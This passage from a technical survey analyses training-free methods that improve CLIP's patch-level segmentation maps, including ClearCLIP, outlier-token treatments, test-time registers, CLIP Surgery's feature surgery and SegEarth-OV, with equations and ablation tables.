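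The same reasoning gives another explanation for why some earlier methods work. Averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector. MaskCLIP doesn't average at all, and value-value attention averages mostly over similar values, so both produce a larger attention output than query-key attention. Lan and colleagues found that attention types with larger outputs tended to score higher in ViT-B/16. They conclude that MaskCLIP's identity attention and value-value attention help mainly because they make the residual part matter less.

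They explain part of SCLIP's success in the same way, treating its doubled attention output as roughly the case $\alpha=2$.

ClearCLIP's results support this fairly well. On the five benchmarks without a background class, query-query attention averages 27.3 with the rest of the block unchanged, while SCLIP averages 35.2 in the paper's reproduction. The difference could come from the added key-key attention or from the doubling. Without the residual connection and the feed-forward network, doubling has no effect because the final normalization cancels it. Adding key-key attention then raises the average only from 37.5 to 37.9, so most of SCLIP's advantage over query-query attention alone probably comes from the doubling.

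Which patches each patch attends to still matters a great deal. With the same two parts removed, query-key attention averages only 27.6, about 10 points below query-query attention. This suggests that SCLIP does more than enlarge the output of CLIP's original attention.

### ClearCLIP's design

ClearCLIP therefore removes the residual connection and the feed-forward network from the last block and replaces query-key attention with self-self attention. With query-query attention, the default, and $S$ as in equation (28), the block computes

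$$A^{(m)}=S\big(Q^{(m)}\big),\qquad Z=X_{\text{attn}},\qquad y_i=\mathrm{LN}(z_i)\,P \tag{41}$$

Lan and colleagues chose query-query attention because it did best in most of their tests.

ClearCLIP removes the feed-forward network for a different reason than CLIP Surgery does. It found that removing the network from unmodified CLIP made little difference. Without the residual connection, however, the network receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, so its output may do harm. The ablation is consistent with this, since removing the network helped only once the residual connection was gone. ClearCLIP also expects the residual connection to do more damage in ViT-L/14, where the residual part is much larger.

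Lan and colleagues attribute the dominant channels to CLIP's training on captions for whole images, which rewards global features. Their evidence is that DINO, which learns without text, has no such channels. But DINO is only one model, and its successor, DINOv2, also learns without text yet has tokens with abnormally large activations.

### Outlier tokens

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to these tokens in DINOv2, OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and DeiT-III (a classifier trained on labelled images). The tokens have a much larger norm, or vector length, than the others, and they tend to appear in areas with little detail, such as a plain background. They carry information about the whole image and have lost much of the information about their own patch.

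Darcet and colleagues suggested that the model uses these uninformative patches as memory. They trained new models with registers, which are extra tokens that do not correspond to any part of the image. The outliers then disappeared from the patches in all three types of model.

Researchers do not agree on what counts as an outlier. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed norm threshold of 75 for OpenCLIP. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) takes the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model, so every model has outliers by definition.

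Jiang and colleagues measured how much global information DINOv2's tokens hold. A linear classifier given only an outlier token identified the ImageNet class 84.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the class token and 73.3% for the token of a central patch.

They also tested whether an outlier's own patch still affects the result, this time in OpenAI's CLIP. They used images of objects with a misleading word written on them, and CLIP chose the written word over the object in 50.5% of cases. When they moved the outliers onto the patches with the writing, the rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the writing. Becoming an outlier therefore seems to erase most of what a patch shows.

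Outlier tokens could make a patch map unreliable at their own positions, and they could also harm it elsewhere, because other patches that attend to them take in their global content. If outlier tokens explain CLIP's poor maps, the second effect must be the larger one, since errors at a few positions could not lower the score on COCO-Stuff to 4.4.

### Four ways to find and treat them

The global patches described in *Explore the Potential of CLIP for Training-Free Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* are tokens of this kind, and they appear mostly in layers 6 to 11. The method in that paper, CLIPtrase, changes the last block's attention to the average cosine similarity between patches' queries, keys and values. It then groups the patches with a clustering algorithm, and the patches in each group vote on a common label. Global patches resemble one another, so they tend to form a group of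 their own, which CLIPtrase discards. If $w_{ij}$ is the similarity between patches $i$ and $j$, it treats patch $i$ as global when

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_j w_{ij}>w_{ii} \tag{42}$$

As written, this rule cannot identify any global patches, because the cosine of a vector with itself is 1, the maximum, and the average can never exceed that. The discarding step did change the results, so the tested version presumably scales the similarities differently.

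Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Calibrated CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation*, look for unusual tokens just before the last block. Their method, SC-CLIP, uses the Local Outlier Factor, which compares how crowded the space around a point is with how crowded it is around the point's neighbours. SC-CLIP replaces the ten most isolated tokens, about 5% of the total, with the average of the adjacent tokens that are not outliers themselves:

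$$\tilde x_i=\frac{1}{|\mathcal N_i|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i}x_j \tag{43}$$

Here $\mathcal N_i$ contains up to eight adjacent patches. Replacing outlier tokens using their neighbours raised the average score from 36.7 to 37.9, while using the mean of all the normal tokens lowered it to 36.1. Replacing only one token gave 37.0, and replacing 15 did no better than replacing ten.

Jin, Yu and colleagues, in *Feature Purification Matters*, a paper at the ICCV conference in 2025, avoid choosing a number of tokens in advance. Their method, SFP, reasons that a patch should attend strongly to itself, while the class token attends strongly to outliers. With token 0 as the class token, patch $i$ is an outlier if

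$$a_{ii}<a_{0i} \tag{44}$$

SFP applies this test after every layer and also replaces outliers with the average of their neighbours. The rule adapts to each image, but query-key attention doesn't guarantee that an ordinary patch attends strongly to itself. The rule could therefore also flag an ordinary patch that the class token attends to because it shows the main object.

Li, Lu and colleagues, in *Target Refocusing via Attention Redistribution for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, a paper at the AAAI conference in 2026, connect outlier tokens with dominant channels. They averaged CLIP's activations over three datasets and found peaks in the same channels each time, including channels 4, 162 and 474. Their method, RF-CLIP, looks at how much of a token's total activation comes from one of these channels. If $D$ is the set of dominant channels, a token is an outlier when

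$$\max_{c\in D}\frac{x_{ic}}{\sum_k x_{ik}}>\frac{5}{d} \tag{45}$$

An average channel has a share of $1/d$, so the threshold is five times the average. The attention a token receives rises roughly exponentially with this share.

Layer normalization helps explain why. Each block normalizes its tokens before it computes queries and keys. If one channel is far larger than the others, the normalized vector approaches $\sqrt{d-1}$ in that channel and $-1/\sqrt{d-1}$ in every other one. For $d = 768$ channels, these values are 27.7 and −0.04. All tokens with the same dominant channel then have nearly the same key, regardless of what their patches show. If every patch's query matches that key, every patch attends to the same few tokens. Real outliers must be less extreme than this, because a token at that limit would carry no information about the image.

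The table shows what the outlier step alone adds to each method.

| Method | Where it acts | Benchmarks | Average mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPtrase | After the last block | 4 | 38.0 → 38.5 |
| SC-CLIP | Before the last block | 5 | 36.7 → 37.9 |
| SFP | After every layer | 2 | 36.9 → 39.2 |
| RF-CLIP | In every layer | 4 | 32.9 → 34.0 |

The rows use different benchmarks and starting points, so they can't be used to rank the methods. All four gains are small compared with the gain from changing the last block. In CLIPtrase, for example, the new attention had already raised the average from 14.5 to 36.9. But this comparison understates the role of outliers, because the new attention also makes patches attend less strongly to them. SC-CLIP and SFP also start from versions of CLIP with self-self attention and no residual connection.

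In RF-CLIP's ablation, averaging the outlier tokens with their neighbours raised the score from 32.9 to 34.0. The control, which did the same to ten random tokens, lowered it from 32.9 to 31.6, so the gain does not come from smoothing in general.

The supplement to *Explore the Potential of CLIP for Training-Free Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* reports a test in which patches in the last block could attend only within the true region of their own class, taken from human annotations. This prevented attention to outliers outside that region, but it raised the average only from 36.9 to 37.7, which suggests that little is left to gain from fixing the last block's attention. If outlier tokens still do serious harm after that fix, they must do it in earlier layers.

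### Removing outliers in earlier layers

Results conflict on whether replacing outliers in earlier layers helps. Bai and colleagues found that replacing outliers before the last block raised the score on VOC21 from 58.2 to 60.3, but starting any earlier lowered it. Starting at one of the first eight layers gave scores between 33.5 and 45.6, and starting at layer 9 gave 8.1. They conclude that a training-free method must leave the earlier layers unchanged. But SFP and RF-CLIP replace outliers throughout the encoder and still improve results.

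This may be partly because SC-CLIP always replaces ten tokens, even in early layers where there may be no outliers, while SFP and RF-CLIP replace only the tokens that meet their criteria. But this does not explain why SC-CLIP did worst when it started at layers 9 to 11, where CLIP does have outliers.

The model also seems to depend on the large activations. Li, Lu and colleagues tried several ways of suppressing outlier tokens. Replacing them with the mean of their neighbours raised the average score from 32.1 to 34.2, but masking them out lowered it to 1.4, and capping their values lowered it to 4.2. Similarly, when Jiang and colleagues set the activations that create outliers in OpenCLIP to zero, its classification accuracy on ImageNet dropped by about 20%.

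### Registers without training

Jiang and colleagues therefore move the large activations instead of deleting them. They traced the outliers in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 to the feed-forward network in layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons are consistently very active at outlier positions. They call these register neurons.

Their method adds one extra token, initially all zeros, to the image's tokens. At each register neuron, it copies the highest activation from any patch to the extra token and sets the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. The outlier then forms in the extra token, which they call a test-time register, instead of in the patches. OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet stays at 71.3%, so the model apparently needs the large activations somewhere, but not in the patch tokens.

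The effect on localization depends on the test. The table gives results for OpenCLIP.

| Test | Original | With a test-time register |
|---|---|---|
| Class token's attention as an object mask, mIoU | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| Same masks, pixel accuracy | 76.0 | 74.2 |
| Trained linear classifier on ADE20K, mIoU | 40.2 | 40.3 |
| Finding objects without labels, VOC 2007 | 30.8 | 30.9 |

In OpenCLIP, the register makes the class token's attention follow objects more closely by one measure but barely changes the other results. In DINOv2, by contrast, the score for finding objects without labels rose from 32.2 to 53.8. Outlier tokens may therefore matter less for localization in OpenCLIP than in DINOv2.

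None of these tests compares patches with text, so they do not show directly what a register does to a patch map. But the linear classifier reaches about 40 on ADE20K even with the outliers in place, while comparing unmodified CLIP's patches with text gives 2.1. The models and training data differ, but the gap is very large. Most patches evidently keep plenty of local information that a comparison with text does not pick up. This fits the idea of dominant channels, since a trained classifier, unlike cosine similarity, can learn to ignore them.

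Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, tested a model trained with registers from the start. For each image with one labelled object, they checked whether the patch most similar to the class token lies inside the object's bounding box. It did for 39.8% of images with OpenCLIP's vision transformer and 37.6% with the register version, even though the registers removed the large norms. They conclude that large norms are not the root cause.

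In their explanation, the model uses background patches as a shortcut for storing what the whole image shows. Captions and image labels don't show where the object is, and attention lets any patch take in content from any other. Experiments on classifiers trained with image labels support this. Restricting attention to local windows in every layer of a small vision transformer raised the share of hits from 50.1% to 59.8%, but lowered classification accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. The bias was also present from the start of training.

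This explanation fits inverted maps better than the one based on dominant channels, because it accounts for why the background in particular would match the object's name. But the test measures similarity to the class token, not to text, and the window experiment did not use CLIP.

### Channels or tokens

The two explanations overlap. RF-CLIP's results suggest that outlier tokens are the patches where the dominant channels are strongest, and Lan and colleagues link their finding to that of Darcet and colleagues. The explanations differ in how many patches are affected. If outlier tokens are the main problem, moving the large activations out of the patches should repair most of the map, even with the residual connection in place. If the dominant channels affect every patch, the map should stay poor until the residual connection is removed. Adding a test-time register to an otherwise unmodified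 CLIP and measuring its patch maps would help decide between them.

For segmentation, the existing results suggest that the large channels matter more than the outlier tokens. Removing the residual connection raised ClearCLIP's average from 22.1 to 38.1, while replacing outliers added between 1 and 2.5 points to similar versions of CLIP. The later gains from replacing outliers also show that removing the residual connection doesn't fix everything, because attention in earlier layers has already mixed the outliers' content into other patches by the last block.

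Bai and colleagues measured this loss of local structure by checking how well the similarity between two patches predicts whether they show the same class. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, CLIP's middle layers scored 0.76, about the same as DINO's 0.77, but its last layer scored 0.66. Either explanation would lead us to expect this decline, since the dominant channels and the outlier tokens emerge around the middle of the network.

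Neither explanation applies to CLIP's ResNets. Bai and colleagues found no outlier tokens in them, and replacing the most unusual positions changed the average score by at most 0.1 points. The ResNets' final attention layer also has no residual connection. Yet CLIP Surgery reports inverted heatmaps in ResNets as well as in vision transformers, so the inversion must have at least one other cause.

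## Removing what all prompts share: CLIP feature surgery

ClearCLIP and the methods for outlier tokens remove unwanted components inside the image encoder. The second half of CLIP Surgery, feature surgery, instead corrects the similarity scores after the encoder has finished. It targets small bright spots that appear in CLIP's heatmaps in places unrelated to the label.

### The same spots for every label

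Li and colleagues found that the spots stay in much the same places when the label changes, and that they appear even when the text is an empty string. Spots caused by mistaking one object for another, or by context such as the water around a boat, would move when the label changed. The researchers propose that CLIP has learned a huge number of categories, each of which uses only a few features, and that the remaining features are redundant for that category but still add to the similarity.

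One can write this by splitting each text vector into a part $m$ that all texts share and a part $u_c$ specific to label $c$. With $\hat y_i$ and $\hat t_c$ for the patch and text vectors scaled to length 1,

$$\hat y_i\cdot\hat t_c=\hat y_i\cdot m+\hat y_i\cdot u_c \tag{46}$$

The first term is the same for every label, so a patch that aligns with $m$ is bright in every heatmap. An empty string names no category, so its heatmap should show mostly this term.

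Li and colleagues also measured the resemblance on PASCAL Context. They found that the maps for labels present in each image were closer to the empty-string map than to a map of zeros. This is a weak test, because if all of CLIP's similarities lie in a narrow band above zero, the label maps will be closer to almost any text's map than to a map of zeros. A flat map with the same average would have been a harder comparison.

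### The four steps

Feature surgery estimates the shared part from the list of labels and subtracts it. For $C$ labels, it first multiplies the patch and text vectors channel by channel, without adding up the channels:

$$f_{ic}=\hat y_i\odot\hat t_c \tag{47}$$

It then gives each label a weight based on how well the label matches the whole image, using the class token's output $\hat y_0$:

$$s_c=\operatorname{softmax}_c(\beta\,\hat y_0\cdot\hat t_c),\qquad w_c=\frac{s_c}{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c'}s_{c'}}=C\,s_c \tag{48}$$

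The third step takes the weighted mean of the products over all labels, and the fourth subtracts this mean and adds up the channels $k$:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}w_c\,f_{ic},\qquad S_{ic}=\sum_k\big(f_{ick}-r_{ik}\big) \tag{49}$$

The map for label $c$ consists of the scores $S_{ic}$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Labels that obviously match the image get more weight, because Li and colleagues think these labels cause more of the noise. But at their setting of $\beta=2$, the weights are nearly equal. A label whose cosine with the image is 0.1 higher than another's gets only $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$ times the weight. Varying $\beta$ from 1 to 10 changed the mSC on COCO by 0.12 points.

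### A simpler form

Multiplying two vectors channel by channel and adding up the results gives their inner product. Since $w_c/C=s_c$, the four steps reduce to

$$S_{ic}=\hat y_i\cdot\hat t_c-\sum_{c'}s_{c'}\,\hat y_i\cdot\hat t_{c'}=\hat y_i\cdot(\hat t_c-\bar t),\qquad \bar t=\sum_{c'}s_{c'}\hat t_{c'} \tag{50}$$

Feature surgery subtracts a weighted average of all the label vectors from each label's vector, then compares the result with the patches as usual.

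A simple example has two patches and three equally weighted labels. The first patch shows a dog, and the second is noisy and matches all three labels about equally.

| | "dog" | "grass" | "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog patch, before | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Dog patch, after | 0.043 | −0.017 | −0.027 |
| Noisy patch, before | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Noisy patch, after | 0.007 | −0.003 | −0.003 |

Before the subtraction, the noisy patch scores almost as high as the dog patch in the map for "dog". Afterwards, its score is less than a sixth of the dog patch's.

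The map for "car" does not improve in the same way. The noisy patch scores −0.003 there and the dog patch −0.027, so the noisy patch still scores higher, and rescaling would turn it into a bright spot. The subtraction moves the scores of noisy patches toward zero, but a score near zero looks dark only if some other patch scores well above it. A map for an absent label can therefore still have bright spots after the subtraction.

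### How the other labels change a map

The average $\bar t$ depends on the list of labels, so the heatmap for "dog" changes when someone adds or removes another label. Suppose "puppy" replaces "car" in the example and the dog patch scores 0.27 for "puppy". The patch's average rises from 0.237 to 0.257, so its score for "dog" falls from 0.043 to 0.023. Without feature surgery, changing the list would not affect the "dog" map.

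With only two labels, equation (50) becomes

$$S_{i1}=s_2\,\hat y_i\cdot(\hat t_1-\hat t_2),\qquad S_{i2}=-s_1\,\hat y_i\cdot(\hat t_1-\hat t_2) \tag{51}$$

After rescaling, the "dog" and "grass" maps are exact inverses of each other, so the darkest patch for "dog" is the brightest for "grass", even if it shows sky.

With a single label, $\bar t$ equals $\hat t_1$ and every score is zero. For this case, Li and colleagues subtract the text vector of an empty string, $\hat t_\varnothing$:

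$$S_i=\hat y_i\cdot(\hat t-\hat t_\varnothing) \tag{52}$$

CLIP Surgery uses this version when a single text has to supply the points for SAM, and when drawing a map for a whole caption. In the paper, the empty string is a start marker followed directly by an end marker. The demo code from xmed-lab instead puts an empty name into each of its sentence templates, giving texts such as "a photo of a .", and averages their vectors, so it also removes what the template wording contributes. The resulting map depends on the choice of reference text but not on a label list.

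### Why segmentation scores change

At any one patch, equation (50) subtracts the same amount from every label's score, so the highest-scoring label stays the same. Li and colleagues conclude that feature surgery does not suit segmentation by argmax or single-label classification. Yet in their ablation, they report that feature surgery improves segmentation by about two points, with or without the changes to the encoder.

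The released code suggests an explanation. It multiplies the products by the class weights before computing the mean, and then subtracts the mean from these weighted products instead of the original ones:

$$S_{ic}^{\text{code}}=w_c\,\hat y_i\cdot\hat t_c-\hat y_i\cdot\bar t \tag{53}$$

This can change how a patch's labels rank. If the whole image has a cosine of 0.28 with "dog" and 0.20 with "grass", the weight for "dog" is $e^{0.16}\approx1.17$ times the weight for "grass". A patch that scores 0.24 for "dog" and 0.26 for "grass" then switches to "dog". The code favours labels that match the whole image. This is similar to a mild form of MaskCLIP's prompt denoising, which drops labels that no patch matches confidently.

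The segmentation experiments may not have used this formula, since xmed-lab released a demo but not the evaluation code. Rescaling each label's map before picking the highest score would also change the ranking. Either way, the two points cannot come from the subtraction alone.

### The two surgeries apart

Li and colleagues tested each half of CLIP Surgery separately on PASCAL Context with ViT-B/16. The encoder changes are value-value attention and the second path. Multi-label mAP measures how well CLIP finds all the labels present in an image.

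| | mSC (%) | Heatmap mIoU | Segmentation mIoU | mIoU with SAM | Multi-label mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | −16.73 | 15.76 | 7.70 | 5.11 | 47.09 |
| Feature surgery only | −18.20 | 15.86 | 9.53 | 5.11 | 52.61 |
| Encoder changes only | 31.15 | 43.47 | 27.52 | 38.76 | 47.09 |
| Both | 34.32 | 46.28 | 29.3 | 40.71 | 52.61 |

Feature surgery on its own makes the map slightly more inverted, so the inversion must lie mainly in the part of the similarity that is specific to each label. If background patches simply scored higher for every text, subtracting the average over labels would have corrected most of the problem. CLIP's background patches match "dog" better than the dog's patches do, even relative to how well they match other labels.

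### Scoring whole images

Feature surgery makes its clearest difference in multi-label recognition, where a model scores each label for the whole image and produces no map. For this task, feature surgery uses the class token's output in place of the patch vectors. Mean average precision (mAP) sorts all the images by their score for a label, measures how far the images that contain the label come ahead of the others, and averages the results over labels.

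The subtraction helps here because scores have to be comparable between images. One photograph may match nearly every text at around 0.25 and another at around 0.20, so the first can score 0.25 for "dog" without containing a dog, while the second contains one and scores only 0.24. Subtracting each image's average score removes this difference in typical scores.

Feature surgery raised mAP on PASCAL Context from 47.09 to 52.61. On NUS-Wide, a large collection of web photographs, mAP rose from 35.58 to 47.19 with ViT-B/16 and from 32.75 to 39.99 with ResNet-50. The ViT-B/16 result is well above the 37.6 of MKT, which fine-tunes the same encoder for this task. Feature surgery also raised the score of TaI-DPT, which tunes its prompts for the task, from 46.99 to 48.55 with ResNet-50.

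A plain softmax over the labels also makes each score relative to the others, and it achieves part of the gain. With ViT-B/16, it reaches 49.40 on PASCAL Context and 42.85 on NUS-Wide. On NUS-Wide, softmax alone gives more than half of feature surgery's improvement over raw cosines.

The encoder changes do not affect mAP because the class token comes from the original path. The gain from feature surgery therefore supports the idea that CLIP's scores contain an offset common to all labels. It does not show that the same offset causes the spots in the patch maps.

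### Noise or a different question

Li and colleagues regard the subtracted part as noise. One can also see the subtraction as changing the question from "where is the dog?" to "where does the image match 'dog' better than the other labels?" The mathematics supports this second reading. If $\hat y_0$ is free to move in any direction, the gradient of a label's log probability in equation (48) is

$$\nabla_{\hat y_0}\log s_c=\beta\,(\hat t_c-\bar t) \tag{54}$$

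This is the text vector of equation (50), multiplied by $\beta$. Feature surgery therefore compares each patch with the direction the image vector would have to move to make "dog" more probable relative to the other labels. With $\beta=2$, the other labels get almost equal weights in the average. CLIP's own classifier uses a scale of up to 100, at which the labels that best match the image would dominate the average.

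How much the two readings differ depends on the list of labels. xmed-lab's demo uses 59, from "airplane" to "wood", though it draws maps for only four of them. The average of so many unrelated labels contains little about any one object, so subtracting it probably removes mostly what all texts share. If the list were "dog", "wolf" and "fox", subtracting the average would also remove much of what makes a patch look like a dog. The map might then highlight a collar or the shape of the ears and leave the rest of the animal dark. Such a map could help explain why the image matches "dog" and not "wolf", but it would score badly on localization.

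Segmentation depends on the label list even without subtraction. In *Test-time Contrastive Concepts for Open-world Semantic Segmentation with Vision-Language Models*, Wysoczańska, Vobecky and colleagues (2024) point out that benchmarks supply a nearly complete list of what the images contain, but a user may want to find only one thing. If the user supplies only "boat", argmax labels every pixel "boat". A similarity threshold could separate the boat from the rest, but CLIP's similarities make it hard to find one that works across queries and datasets.

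A common remedy is to add "background" as a second label. Wysoczańska and colleagues found that this word appears in web captions much more often than the names of PASCAL VOC's classes, and with images of very varied colours and textures. This makes it a reasonable general contrast, but it fails for a query such as "tree", because backgrounds often contain trees, and it does not reliably separate a boat from the water around it.

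They therefore generate contrasting labels for each query, such as "water" for "boat", either from the text in the model's training data or by asking a language model. They test this with IoU-single, a metric that evaluates one query at a time without using the benchmark's other labels. The generated labels consistently improve results across seven segmentation methods or encoders.

This is a reason to choose the rival labels deliberately. With feature surgery, adding "water" to the list should darken the water in the map for "boat", because water patches match "water" strongly, which raises the average that is subtracted there.

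### Subtracting the whole image from its patches

Later work has applied subtraction to the image vectors instead of the text vectors. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SegEarth-OV*, a method for segmenting satellite and aerial images, noticed that patches resemble the class token even where they should not. In one picture that CLIP recognized as a building, the class token also matched roads and pavements. The follow-up paper *Annotation-Free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation for Remote-Sensing Images* (2025) describes this as global attributes that have "leaked" into the patches. SegEarth-OV subtracts part of the class token's output from every patch, with $\lambda=0.3$ on all datasets:

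$$(y_i-\lambda y_0)\cdot t_c=y_i\cdot t_c-\lambda\,y_0\cdot t_c \tag{55}$$

The added term depends on the label but not on the patch, the reverse of feature surgery. It therefore leaves heatmaps unchanged, unless one then rescales the corrected patch vectors to length 1. It does change the segmentation, because it penalizes labels that match the whole image.

The subtraction raised mIoU on the land-cover benchmark OpenEarthMap from 37.6 to 39.3. The overlap score rose from 26.4 to 27.9 for buildings in one set of satellite images and from 58.7 to 59.5 for flood water. The model without the subtraction already used self-self attention, omitted the last block's residual connection and feed-forward network, and included a trained network that sharpens the feature grid.

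SegEarth-OV penalizes labels that match the whole image, while xmed-lab's code for CLIP Surgery favours them, and both groups report better segmentation. The label lists may explain why opposite approaches could both help. Most of PASCAL Context's 59 labels are absent from any given photograph, so favouring the likely ones removes many false matches. Remote-sensing benchmarks have far fewer classes, and several usually appear together, so the larger risk is that neighbouring regions are mislabelled as the dominant class.

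*What's in an Earth Embedding* keeps the form of equation (52) but uses no text. It subtracts a mean noise estimate from the vector that represents a place and compares the result with the patches, so its maps depend on how it estimates that mean rather than on a list of labels.

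## Which changes do the work: the controlled comparisons

The best evidence of which change improves the map comes from ablations, which add or remove one part of a method at a time. The ablations below all use ViT-B/16 and measure segmentation with mIoU. "Full block" means CLIP's last block with its residual connection and feed-forward network, and "reduced block" means the same block without either.

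### Removing parts of the last block

In the ClearCLIP paper, Lan and colleagues used query-query attention throughout and removed the two other parts separately and together.

| Last block | VOC20 | Context59 | COCO-Stuff | Cityscapes | ADE20K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 68.4 | 24.9 | 14.7 | 20.8 | 7.6 | 27.3 |
| No feed-forward network | 62.8 | 25.5 | 14.6 | 19.5 | 6.9 | 25.9 |
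| No residual connection | 77.6 | 31.8 | 21.0 | 23.4 | 14.7 | 33.7 |
| Neither | 80.9 | 35.9 | 23.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 | 37.5 |

Removing the residual connection improves results by 6.4 points with the feed-forward network in place and by 11.6 without it. Removing the feed-forward network lowers them by 1.4 points when the residual connection is kept, mostly because of VOC20, but raises them by 3.8 when the residual connection is also removed.

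This is hard to reconcile with CLIP Surgery's view that feed-forward networks push features toward the wrong labels. If the last network did that by itself, removing it should have helped in the full block too. The result fits better with ClearCLIP's explanation that the network does harm when its inputs are unfamiliar.

### Attention or the rest of the block

ClearCLIP and NACLIP each report the four scores needed to compare the effect of new attention with that of a reduced block. ClearCLIP's new attention is query-query, and it reports averages over the five benchmarks above. NACLIP uses key-key attention plus a Gaussian that favours nearby patches, and it reports averages over all eight benchmarks.

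| | Neither change | New attention only | Reduced block only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClearCLIP | 12.6 | 27.3 | 27.6 | 37.5 |
| NACLIP | 13.6 | 27.9 | 29.7 | 39.4 |

Either change alone adds 14 to 16 points. Whichever comes second adds only 10 to 12, so the credit each one gets depends on the order. One can average over the two orders. Let $f_{ab}$ be the score, where $a=1$ if the attention is new and $b=1$ if the block is reduced. The attention's share of the gain is then

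$$c_{\text{attn}}=\tfrac12\big[(f_{10}-f_{00})+(f_{11}-f_{01})\big] \tag{56}$$

and swapping the roles of $a$ and $b$ gives the share of the reduced block. For ClearCLIP, the attention gets 12.3 points and the reduced block 12.6. For NACLIP, the figures are 12.0 and 13.8. Lan and colleagues call the residual connection the primary source of noise, but by this measure, CLIP's attention does about as much damage as the rest of the block.

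The results differ greatly between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. With CLIP's original attention in the reduced block, Hajimiri and colleagues got 81.4 on VOC20, compared with 79.7 for the complete NACLIP method. On VOC21, which includes the background, the original attention got only 37.5, compared with 58.9 for NACLIP. With the original attention, the reduced block probably gives most patches a similar summary of the whole picture, which is often enough to name the one object in a VOC photograph but not to find its edges.

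With VOC20 excluded from the averages, NACLIP's new attention alone adds 13.6 points, the reduced block alone adds 13.8, and the two together add 25.1. Their gains therefore overlap less than in the full averages, and the two changes seem to correct mostly different problems.

### The same block with different attention

Lan and colleagues also removed the residual connection and the feed-forward network from other methods while keeping each method's attention. The table shows averages over the same five benchmarks.

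| Attention | Full block | Reduced block |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key, as in CLIP | 12.6 | 27.6 |
| Identity, as in MaskCLIP | 28.0 | 29.3 |
| Query-query | 27.3 | 37.5 |
| Query-query plus key-key, as in SCLIP | 35.2 | 37.0 |

The paper reports averages of 29.5 for MaskCLIP and 37.9 for SCLIP in the reduced block, but its individual benchmark scores average 29.3 and 37.0. With the corrected averages, adding key-key attention to query-query attention slightly lowers the score once the two parts are removed.

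Averaging over similar patches adds about eight points in the reduced block. In the full block it seems to bring no benefit, since identity attention does as well as query-query attention. The residual connection evidently hides most of the effect of averaging there.

Identity attention gains little, and perhaps nothing, from the reduced block. MaskCLIP's average of 28.0 includes a Cityscapes score of 12.6 from another paper's tests, while Wang and colleagues measured 24.9 there. With their figures for MaskCLIP, the average in the full block is 31.0, above the score in the reduced block.

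GEM's attention averages 37.8 with only the final attention layer's output, compared with 37.2 for the complete method. The second path that GEM inherited from CLIP Surgery may therefore be unnecessary for segmentation with this encoder.

### Whether the learned matrices matter

Wang and colleagues tested how much CLIP's learned matrices contribute to self-self attention by replacing $W_q$ and $W_k$ in SCLIP with other matrices, including random ones.

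| Matrix used to compare tokens | VOC21 | Context59 | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_q$ and $W_k$ (SCLIP's default) | 59.1 | 34.2 | 22.4 |
| $W_q$ only | 58.2 | 33.5 | 21.7 |
| $W_k$ only | 58.4 | 33.1 | 21.8 |
| None | 57.5 | 33.0 | 21.5 |
| One random matrix | 57.1 | 32.4 | 20.6 |
| Sixteen random matrices | 58.1 | 32.7 | 21.2 |
| Trained on 64 labelled images per dataset | 60.4 | 34.7 | 22.6 |

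Unmodified CLIP scores 18.8 on VOC21 in the same tests, so a single random matrix achieves 95% of SCLIP's gain. A matrix trained for the task scores only 1.3 points higher than SCLIP's default.

A random matrix works because it roughly preserves similarities. If the entries of a $d\times d$ matrix $R$ are independent, with mean zero and variance $s^2$, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_iR)\cdot(x_jR)\big]=d\,s^2\,(x_i\cdot x_j) \tag{57}$$

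Comparing tokens after a random projection is therefore a noisy version of comparing them directly. The information about which patches belong together must already be in the tokens that enter the last block, so explanations that depend on what queries or keys represent, such as NACLIP's reason for choosing keys, are unlikely to be right.

However, the scores for single matrices conflict with other papers. For key-key attention in the full block, Wang and colleagues report 58.4 on VOC21 and 21.8 on COCO-Stuff. Hajimiri and colleagues report 36.0 and 15.1 for what should be the same model, with the same image size and sliding window. ClearCLIP's scores for query-query attention in the full block are also much lower than SCLIP's, at 14.7 compared with 21.7 on COCO-Stuff.

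Differences in class names could explain part of the gap on VOC21, but probably not all of it. Another possible explanation is that the single-matrix runs doubled the attention output, as SCLIP does by default, although the formula for them does not include the doubling. If so, the comparison between matrices would still be fair, but the high scores would depend on both the doubling and the similarity between tokens.

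### Sharper attention and local attention

Wang and colleagues also tried simpler ways to make CLIP's features local. They sharpened the original attention by dividing its scores by 2 instead of 8, confined it to small windows, or replaced the last layer's attention weights with an earlier layer's.

| Attention in the last layer | VOC21 | Context59 | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.8 | 13.3 | 5.7 |
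| Sharpened | 21.7 | 9.5 | 4.1 |
| Window three patches wide | 42.9 | 25.5 | 16.0 |
| Layer 1's weights | 41.5 | 26.2 | 16.8 |
| Layer 3's weights | 43.0 | 26.4 | 16.2 |
| Layer 5's weights | 41.7 | 26.8 | 15.4 |
| Layer 7's weights | 21.9 | 17.3 | 10.1 |
| SCLIP | 59.1 | 34.2 | 22.4 |

Sharpening raises the VOC21 score by 2.9 points but lowers the other two. It gives more weight to the tokens that already score highest, which can't help if those are the wrong tokens.

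Small windows and attention from the first five layers all score about the same as MaskCLIP, which gets 43.4, 26.4 and 16.7. Wang and colleagues note that early layers attend to fairly small regions, so these may all be versions of the same change. Attention from layer 7 does much worse.

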